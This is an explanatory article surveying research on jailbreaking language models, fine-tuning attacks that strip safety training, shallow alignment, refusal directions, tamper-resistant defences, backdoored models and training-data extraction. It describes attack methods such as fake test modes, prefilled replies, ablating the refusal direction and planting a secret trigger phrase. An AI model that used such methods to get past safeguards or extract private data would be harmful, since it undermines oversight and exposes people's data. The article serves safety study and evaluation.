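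An attacker can do more in a conversation than in a single message, because a request that looks alarming on its own may look like a natural next step after several harmless ones. Zou and colleagues noticed this in 2023, when starting with a word game helped their suffix work on Claude 2. Wei and colleagues listed attacks over several turns as an open question the same year. Benchmarks have been slow to include these attacks, and the MLCommons test still covers only single messages.

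Changing the style of a request takes no special tools. One of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. Wei and colleagues tried an attack based on poems in 2023, but it succeeded on only 12% of requests for each of the two stronger models. The more recent success of poetry against 31 systems may reflect better poems, different requests or a different standard of success. Whatever the reason, it is evidence against the idea that developers only need to train against the attacks they already know.

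### Tests of 2026 models

Struppek and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They ran three attacks through the official paid interface, and the attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

| Attack | Overall success | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
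|---|---|---|---|
| A pretended test mode without restrictions | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A pretended identity with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the developer's instructions |
| A prewritten start to the reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the opening of the reply |

The pretended test mode is the most troubling of these attacks. Someone had posted that prompt on social media to attack an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Wei and colleagues had already tested prompts of the same general type in 2023, and those prompts failed on Claude v1.3. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks produced more than confused text. FAR.AI doesn't state how many requests it used or how it judged the replies, so the exact percentages deserve less weight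 than the contrast with the direct requests, all of which the model refused.

DeepSeek's models already had a poor record. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked. But even V4-Pro can look fairly safe when tested with different attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, gives it 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to PAIR and gradient-guided suffixes from a public benchmark. Those attacks date from 2023, and a few sentences from social media can still defeat a model that resists them.

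The MLCommons results are also much milder. Across all eight models, including V4-Pro, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The 18.65% figure averages eleven known attacks, weak and strong, on subjects from weapons to defamation, whereas FAR.AI reported three attacks that worked. Role-play, fixed templates and requests in unusual formats were the most effective of the eleven.

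Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest this may be because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Claude v1.3 did this in 2023. It rejected every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, as well as a harmless request in the same role-play format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, some other method worked. Training a model to recognize particular attacks can improve its score on a benchmark of known attacks without protecting it from new ones.

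### Why reported success rates differ

An attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. Early studies often used a list of phrases typical of refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares such a check with a trained classifier and with a language model that grades each reply. The grade is

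(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. A reply with s = 4 and c = 3 gets 0.625 and counts as a success, because it exceeds 0.5. The table shows average success rates over the study's three models, with 50 requests for each.

| Attack | List of refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Graded by a language model |
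|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little online text | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Gradient-guided suffix | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Request set inside nested fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| No attack | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranks highest or lowest in the table, depending on the column. The researchers read the 50 replies that one model gave to translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The phrase list counted these as jailbreaks because they contained no apology. No judge in the table is consistently the strictest, and their disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. The grading model also served as the judge inside PAIR and wrote the persuasive prompts, so its grades for those two attacks were not independent.

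Even careful researchers use different standards to judge whether an attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues counted any reply on the requested subject as a success, regardless of quality. For most subjects, Maple and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if it gives usable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable, so even a useless reply can be unsafe. Their automatic judge tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Nine people who labelled 40 replies agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but less well on whether a reply treated harm as acceptable (0.54) or gave usable help (0.63).

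The number of replies each attack is allowed can change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* first allowed a nested-fiction attack one reply per request and a rewriting attack up to 25, and rewriting succeeded more often, 64% to 32%. When both were allowed at most five replies, fiction succeeded more often, 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal. Repeated attempts that produce the same reply give an attack no further chance to succeed, so *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request as a share of all attempts.

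Most attacks have adjustable parts, such as the wording of a template or the length of a conversation, and researchers tend to publish the version that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also reporting how far the best version's success rate exceeds the average, and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. If three versions succeed on 20%, 30% and 70% of requests, the published rate would be 70%, which is 30 points above the average of 40%. The share of requests on which at least one version succeeds could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

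The choice of requests matters because some models comply with harmful requests without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a grading model rated Vicuna's replies to 24% of the plain requests as harmful, so an attack that reached 34% had added only ten percentage points. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their larger test by keeping only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused. Maple and colleagues instead subtracted the safe-reply rate under attack from the rate without it, which gives 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points for their whole panel. The subtraction isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make an already unsafe model look better than it is, because its safe-reply rate had little room to drop.

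*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one prompt method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI uses this estimate to try to avoid percentages in its headline results. The estimate still depends on the judge, the requests and the tools, but it includes the attacker's budget in the result.

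## What happens to safety training when the model itself is altered?

Someone who can only send prompts has to find an input that safety training failed to cover. Someone who can change the model can weaken the training itself, and plain harmful requests may then be enough. The attacker no longer searches for an input x, but for a change Δ to the weights θ. The usual way to find one is to fine-tune on requests xᵢ paired with the replies yᵢ that the attacker wants:

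find the Δ that minimizes −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δ).

Developers use the same objective for instruction tuning, and it works equally well whether the replies refuse or comply.

An attacker can alter a model by modifying its released weights or by using a fine-tuning service. A company that runs such a service chooses the training method and can check the examples, but the developer of a released model cannot even restrict who uses it, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. With either kind of access, an attacker may be able to weaken the model's refusals and expose its training text.

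### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat using its released weights, training each on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful replies. They tested the models on 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful grade, before and after fine-tuning.

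| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and fine-tuning Llama-2 on them took only five weight updates. The test requests differed from the examples and covered many subjects, so the models had not just memorized the ten replies.

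In the obedience examples, the model adopts a new identity and carries out harmless requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. GPT-4 did flag all 100 of the openly harmful examples, whereas the moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the replies. A provider can therefore improve its screening, but an attacker can respond with examples that contain nothing to screen out. (The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication, so the company may have changed its checks since.)

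A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data, for example to make a school tutor, could weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. The damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

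A provider can mix examples of refusals into the customer's fine-tuning data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. An attacker who has the weights can also leave the refusals out.

### Newer models

Later models have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models on Dolly. On their measure of harmfulness, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 to 25.5 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 0 to 24.7. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which deliberate overtraining on as few as ten harmless examples jailbroke a model.

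Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed in *GRP-Obliteration* that an attacker can train a model to carry out harmful requests without supplying example replies. They used group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour. The model writes several replies to a harmful request, a second model scores them by how directly and usefully they carry out the request, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The attacker supplies only the request and the scoring rule.

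Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single request made all 15 models it tested unsafe. The models had 7 to 20 billion weights and included versions of GPT-OSS, Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek. The request was fairly mild and mentioned no violence, illegal activity or explicit content, yet training GPT-OSS-20B on it made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests in every category of a broad safety benchmark. The models kept most of their general abilities, as measured by six benchmarks.

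The spread from one mild request to every category of harm suggests that these models do not learn a separate refusal for each. Microsoft still sees value in safety training, which reduces harmful output in many real deployments, but advises teams to repeat their safety tests whenever they adapt a model. The result does not show how much effort the attack would take on models with far more than 20 billion weights.

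### Shallow alignment

Why does so little training undo so much? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. To measure this, they compared each aligned model with the base model it came from, one token position at a time. For a request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a reply, y₁ to yₖ₋₁, the divergence at position k is

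Dₖ = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and grows as they move apart.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at the first position, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, D₁ is about 2.2. If at a later position the aligned model gives one token 60% and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

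The researchers fed harmful replies to the Llama-2 and Gemma models and computed Dₖ at each position. Dₖ was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful reply was under way, the aligned models continued it largely as their base models would have done.

Two further experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers began the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with a short refusal phrase. With the best phrase, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it, so safety training only needs to make the opening of a refusal likely. In the second experiment, the researchers began the aligned Llama-2 model's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the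 time with five such tokens and 57.0% with 40. The prewritten openings that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 exploit the same weakness.

Fine-tuning attacks also mainly change the model's predictions for the first tokens of a reply. One experiment fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were largest at the start of the replies, because the model had assigned those openings very low probability. The updates therefore changed its predictions there the most. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

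Qi and colleagues blame the training data for this shallowness. People who write demonstrations do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what follows one.

They tested the explanation by training the model on the missing examples, replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Training on 256 of these and some ordinary data cut the success rate of the five-token opening from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of gradient-guided suffixes from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. The model remained almost as useful. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid its safety training, though less thoroughly in some cases.

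For fine-tuning services, they proposed limiting how far training can move the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the gradient from each training token by

w = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β),

where P_old is the probability that the original aligned model gives the token, P_new is its current probability, and β sets the strictness of the limit. Training starts with P_new = P_old and w = 1. If the token then becomes 100 times more likely, w falls to 0.0002 with β = 2, which nearly stops further change, but only to 0.77 with β = 0.1. The method uses high values of β at the start of a reply and low ones after it. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the limit. Models trained this way on ordinary tasks usually performed about as well as with normal fine-tuning, although Llama-2's accuracy on arithmetic problems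 was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The limit only protects a service that controls the training, since someone with the weights can choose another objective.

### Do training signals weaken along a reply?

Bach and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the mathematics of training. Each token in a reply depends on all the earlier ones, so they argue that weights affecting early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while weights affecting late tokens receive them from few. The signal also weakens as it passes through a longer context. On this account, safety training changes the beginning of a reply but does not fully align the later tokens.

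To locate the unfinished parts, the researchers looked for tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 of these "base-favored" tokens at early positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts are weak evidence by themselves, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model. The count is also higher at the start of a reply, where training is supposed to have worked best, though the researchers attribute those early tokens to competition between old and new preferences.

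Their interventions are more informative. Penalizing the base-favored tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text reduced the success rate of a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built a similar penalty into further training, which reduced the success rate of longer harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. With this training, gradient-guided suffixes succeeded against Llama-2 0.4% of the time, close to the 1.6% that the researchers measured for training with halfway refusals.

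These results show that keeping a model from reverting to its base model's behavior deep into a reply makes it safer, but they do not explain why that behavior persisted. Halfway refusals worked, which is evidence against a strong version of the gradient account, because ordinary training did affect later tokens once the examples required it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides further evidence that the depth of alignment depends on the training method. Its staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe text between token positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version, averaged over three models.

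A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally introduces an assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the network's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly the further the reply had gone. So alignment can be shallow in a model's output even when the information needed to refuse is still present inside the model.

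### A direction for refusal

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, found that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The researchers located it by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from their activations made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well.

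Anyone who has the weights can therefore suppress refusals without fine-tuning the model. The finding may also explain why training on one request weakens refusals in every category of harm, since refusals that depend on a shared mechanism would weaken together.

Later work shows that the single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, so infinitely many directions control refusal.

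In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, from declining to help with crimes to asking for missing information. The directions for these were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). But strengthening any of them had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and mainly the style of refusal differed. Removing the safety direction was more selective. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The original finding therefore holds up reasonably well for safety refusals, the kind that matters for jailbreaks, but less well for refusal in general.

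Models also seem to recognize harm separately from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Together with the evidence on shallow alignment, this suggests that many attacks break the link between detecting harm and refusing, and that this link may be easier to break than the detection itself.

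### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers try to make safety training survive changes to the weights. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still be safe. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this approach both to refusals and to restricting knowledge about weapons. It describes its method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks that the researchers tried, and presents this as evidence that the problem is tractable.

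Outside tests have been less favourable. Bakman and colleagues report that a 2025 evaluation found that adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, could circumvent this method and others like it. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred. That is still far more than the six steps that broke Llama-2, though the figures are only roughly comparable because steps differ in size. Studies also use different attacks, threat models and measures, so *TamperBench* proposes a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 models with downloadable weights.

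An attacker may also not need to fine-tune a protected model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that these defences assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but the model has often already learned it in pretraining. Well-known ways of getting past refusals without fine-tuning raised attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three benchmarks. Defences against fine-tuning therefore need testing against jailbreaks too. The harmful knowledge that models gain in pretraining is also a reason to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

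Tamper-resistant training can make some attacks harder or more expensive, which helps when attackers have little skill or money. But the published evidence does not support releasing a model's weights on the assumption that it will keep refusing harmful requests.

### Models that fail after one harmless update

Simulating an update during training can also make a model less safe. Bakman and colleagues trained models to behave well in tests and misbehave after a single gradient step on harmless data. They distinguish two properties using a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an unacceptable output for input x. A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. It is robust to an update dataset V if this remains true after one gradient step on V, whatever the size of the step.

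A model that is safe now can become unsafe after an update to its weights, and no amount of querying can rule this out. The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, or with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the output equals the input, so no query can distinguish the two versions. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Suppose the update subtracts from each weight 0.01 times the other. The first network barely changes, and now multiplies its input by 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. In the second, w₂ becomes 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0, so the output is always zero. A large network has enough spare weights that they can be set to make the update produce a specific forbidden output instead.

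To see whether this can happen in language models, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to behave well with their current weights but badly after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. For safety, behaving badly meant answering harmful requests. For privacy, it meant revealing facts about invented authors that the models were supposed to withhold. The table shows the share of safe replies to one set of 500 harmful requests, and a leakage score from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

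| Data used for the one step | Llama: safe replies | Llama: leakage | Mistral: safe replies | Mistral: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 0 | 94.8% | 0 |
| The 32 instructions from training | 8.5% | 1 | 4.4% | 1 |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 9.4% | 1 | 23.2% | 1 |
| Dolly | 22.3% | 1 | 8.0% | 0.175 |
| Mathematics problems | 92.3% | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |

The original versions of both models changed far less after the same updates. On two other sets of harmful requests, the altered models still gave safe replies about half the time after the update they had been trained for. Another altered version answered trivia questions honestly before the update and falsely afterwards.

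Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they do not claim that normal training produces models this fragile. Their language models do not use the exact construction in the proof, so a broad enough test might reveal the weakness before any update. The researchers reply that someone building such a model could train it to pass any known test. The danger is most realistic for people who download weights from a source they have little reason to trust.

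These results imply that a safety score applies only to the weights that were tested. A team that fine-tunes a model needs to test its own version, and someone vetting a model for others to adapt should try several kinds of update. A tester who tried only the mathematics problems would have missed the failure almost entirely. Testing the final version can also miss a planted weakness. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful replies to 4.2% of the test requests without the phrase and to 63.3% of the same requests with it.

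## How do models memorize training text, and how is it extracted?

An attacker who removes a model's refusals can extract training text only if the model has memorized some. Which passages a model memorizes depends on how often they occur in the data, how large the model is and how its developer trained it. How much of that text the attacker can extract also depends on what they already know.

### Why training stores some texts

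Pretraining rewards memorization directly. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁),

which reaches zero only when the model gives every token of the document a probability of 1. A model has far too few weights to do this for all its training data, so most of the improvement has to come from patterns that many documents share. But a passage that occurs hundreds of times adds to the total loss each time, so learning its exact wording can lower that total as much as learning a common pattern.

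Large language models can memorize training text even though they barely overfit. Overfitting means predicting training data much better than new text, and researchers used to expect memorization only in models that did this. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, but that figure is an average, and the model can still predict a small number of documents almost perfectly.

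Repetition doesn't explain why a model would memorize something it has seen only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorize such examples to be accurate. His theory is about classification, such as learning to recognize birds from n labelled photographs. A few combinations of species, angle and lighting are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Many of the rare combinations will appear exactly once among the n photographs.

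A combination that appears once may have a true frequency of about 1/n, in which case it will probably appear again in new photographs and remembering its label will help. It may also be so rare that it will almost never appear again, and remembering its label is useless. The program can't tell which is the case from one photograph, so it has to memorize the useless labels along with the useful ones or lose accuracy on all of them.

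Feldman measures how far a program has memorized the label of example i by

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i].

If a program labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training set and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the score is 0.75, which is high enough to count as memorized. He then proves a lower bound on the cost of not memorizing:

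expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × E[number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong],

where τ depends on n and on how the frequencies are distributed. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples then appear only once, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a program that doesn't fit its training data well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15%.

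Experimental support for Feldman's theory comes mainly from classifiers. Feldman points to image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which prevents them from memorizing individual labels. On pictures of house numbers, one such classifier reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained normally. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that study as confirmation but finds it unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorized rare examples also help a model combine things it has learned separately.

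The theory's implications are less clear for a language model that recites a page of text. A classifier can memorize that a photograph shows a bird without storing the photograph. Next-token prediction is a kind of classification, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label, so a model may need to retain a rare fact from a single document to answer questions about it. But language models also memorize random identifiers, which rarely help predict anything else. Feldman's argument is a good reason to expect that preventing all memorization would reduce accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't establish that memorizing the long passages researchers have extracted was necessary.

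### Generating, ranking and verifying

Early extraction attacks worked on small models under artificial conditions, or required the attacker to know roughly what the secret was. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. They used the model's probabilities but not its weights, and they looked for any training text rather than a particular person's data. They chose GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had collected its training data from public web pages, so extracting it would do little harm. OpenAI had not released the dataset, so the researchers couldn't accidentally design an attack around it.

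They first generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods. The first method started from an empty prompt, but it kept producing the same few texts. The second also started from an empty prompt but made the opening more random. The third started from a few words of a web page.

They then had to pick out the samples that were most likely to be memorized. The obvious measure is perplexity,

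exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)),

which is 2 if the model gives the tokens a typical probability of 50%, and about 1.1 if it gives them 90%. Low perplexity alone turned out to be a poor guide, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to dull text, such as one sentence repeated over and over. The researchers therefore looked for samples that GPT-2 predicted surprisingly well compared with some other measure of how predictable the text was. They tried smaller versions of GPT-2, an ordinary file-compression program, and GPT-2's own perplexity on the same text in lower case. A compression program shrinks a repeated sentence to almost nothing, so text that GPT-2 finds easy and the compressor finds hard is a promising candidate.

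Three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it gave 18 combinations. For each, the researchers took 100 samples from the top 1,000, leaving out near-duplicates, and searched the web for matching text. OpenAI then compared all 1,800 candidates with the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 candidates were memorized, for four of the six rankings.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | Empty prompt, more random opening | Opening from the web |
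|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Compared with a compression program | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The team confirmed 604 different memorized texts, about a third of the candidates. Ranking candidates by comparison with the compression program found the most memorized texts, but these were often widely copied, such as news headlines and software licences, and only one contained a long random-looking string. Ranking by comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13 such strings. An attacker looking for secrets might therefore do better with a ranking that finds fewer memorized texts overall.

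Most of the 604 texts were harmless. They included 109 news texts, 79 log files or error reports, and 54 licences or copyright notices. But 46 of the non-news texts named people, and 32 texts contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers got that person's permission to use it as an example.

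Carlini and colleagues call a text k-eidetic memorized if the model can produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. Memorization is more worrying when k is smaller. They found several cases with k = 1, including a random string of 87 characters that appeared ten times, all in one document. They also extracted the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

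The 604 texts are certainly an undercount, since the team examined only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples it generated. Small changes to the prompt could also greatly affect how much memorized text GPT-2 reproduced. Given only the first digits of π, it continued correctly for 25 digits, but when the prompt also named the number, it continued for 799. None of the 273 memorized texts extracted using openings from web pages reappeared reliably when the researchers reused the same opening, but nearly all did when the prompt included everything that preceded the text in the original document.

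### Tests that start from the training data

The standard test of memorization, discoverable extraction, uses this dependence on context. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀ from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether the model's most likely continuation is exactly z₅₁ to z₁₀₀. These lengths are a convention, and some researchers use 32 tokens for each half.

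A developer can run this test on its own training data, but an outsider without the data cannot. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines extractable memorization as the training data an attacker can efficiently obtain by querying a model without knowing the training set beforehand. The 604 texts extracted from GPT-2 are examples. Discoverable extraction can overstate the danger from outsiders because they wouldn't know which prompts to use. Measurements of extractable memorization depend on how good the attack is, so they can miss some of what the weights contain.

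This difference gives some models little protection. Nasr and colleagues used existing methods to extract gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon, although ChatGPT, an aligned model, required a new attack. Some real attackers also already have part of the text, such as a former employee who remembers how a confidential memo begins and wants the rest.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

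Larger models generally memorize more. Hayes and colleagues ran discoverable extraction on Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, using 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% of the passages, the one with 2.8 billion reproduced 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%. These emails are only part of the training data, so the percentages don't apply to all of it.

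The GPT-2 study shows the effects of model size and repetition together. One training document contained a long list of links to Reddit, some of them repeated many times. Carlini and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-2 the part that all the links share and generated 10,000 continuations with each. The largest version produced all ten of the listed links that occurred at least 33 times, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The medium version, with about 345 million weights, produced four of the ten, and the smallest produced none. When the researchers also supplied the start of each link's unique part and searched harder, the medium version produced four more, and the smallest produced only the link that occurred 359 times.

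OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data, so GPT-2 trained roughly 400 times on a link that occurred 33 times in the document. The threshold of 33 is therefore specific to GPT-2. Removing duplicate documents wouldn't have prevented this memorization, because the repeats were all in one document. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that phone numbers in Pythia's training data were easier to extract the more often they occurred.

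Longer prompts also extract more memorized text. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The gains shrank as the prompts grew, and they could not extract some passages from other books in the training data at any length they tried.

These are tendencies, and a developer's choices can outweigh them. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues extracted about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B, models of about the same size. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, have not disclosed whether they trained on the same collection of books as Meta, so their models may have been trained on fewer copies. But the models also differed on books that all the developers had very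 probably used. Among Meta's models of similar size, newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones.

### From yes or no to a probability

Discoverable extraction gives a single yes-or-no result, which can miss memorized text. On the Enron passages, Hayes and colleagues compared it with their measure, the probability that a passage appears at least once in n samples. They can compute this probability by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text.

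The usual test missed many passages that repeated sampling could extract. It extracted 1.3% of the Enron passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With 500,000 samples per passage, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails the model had never seen. With unlimited samples, the figure for the Enron passages was 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it was 16.07%, compared with 3.07% on the usual test.

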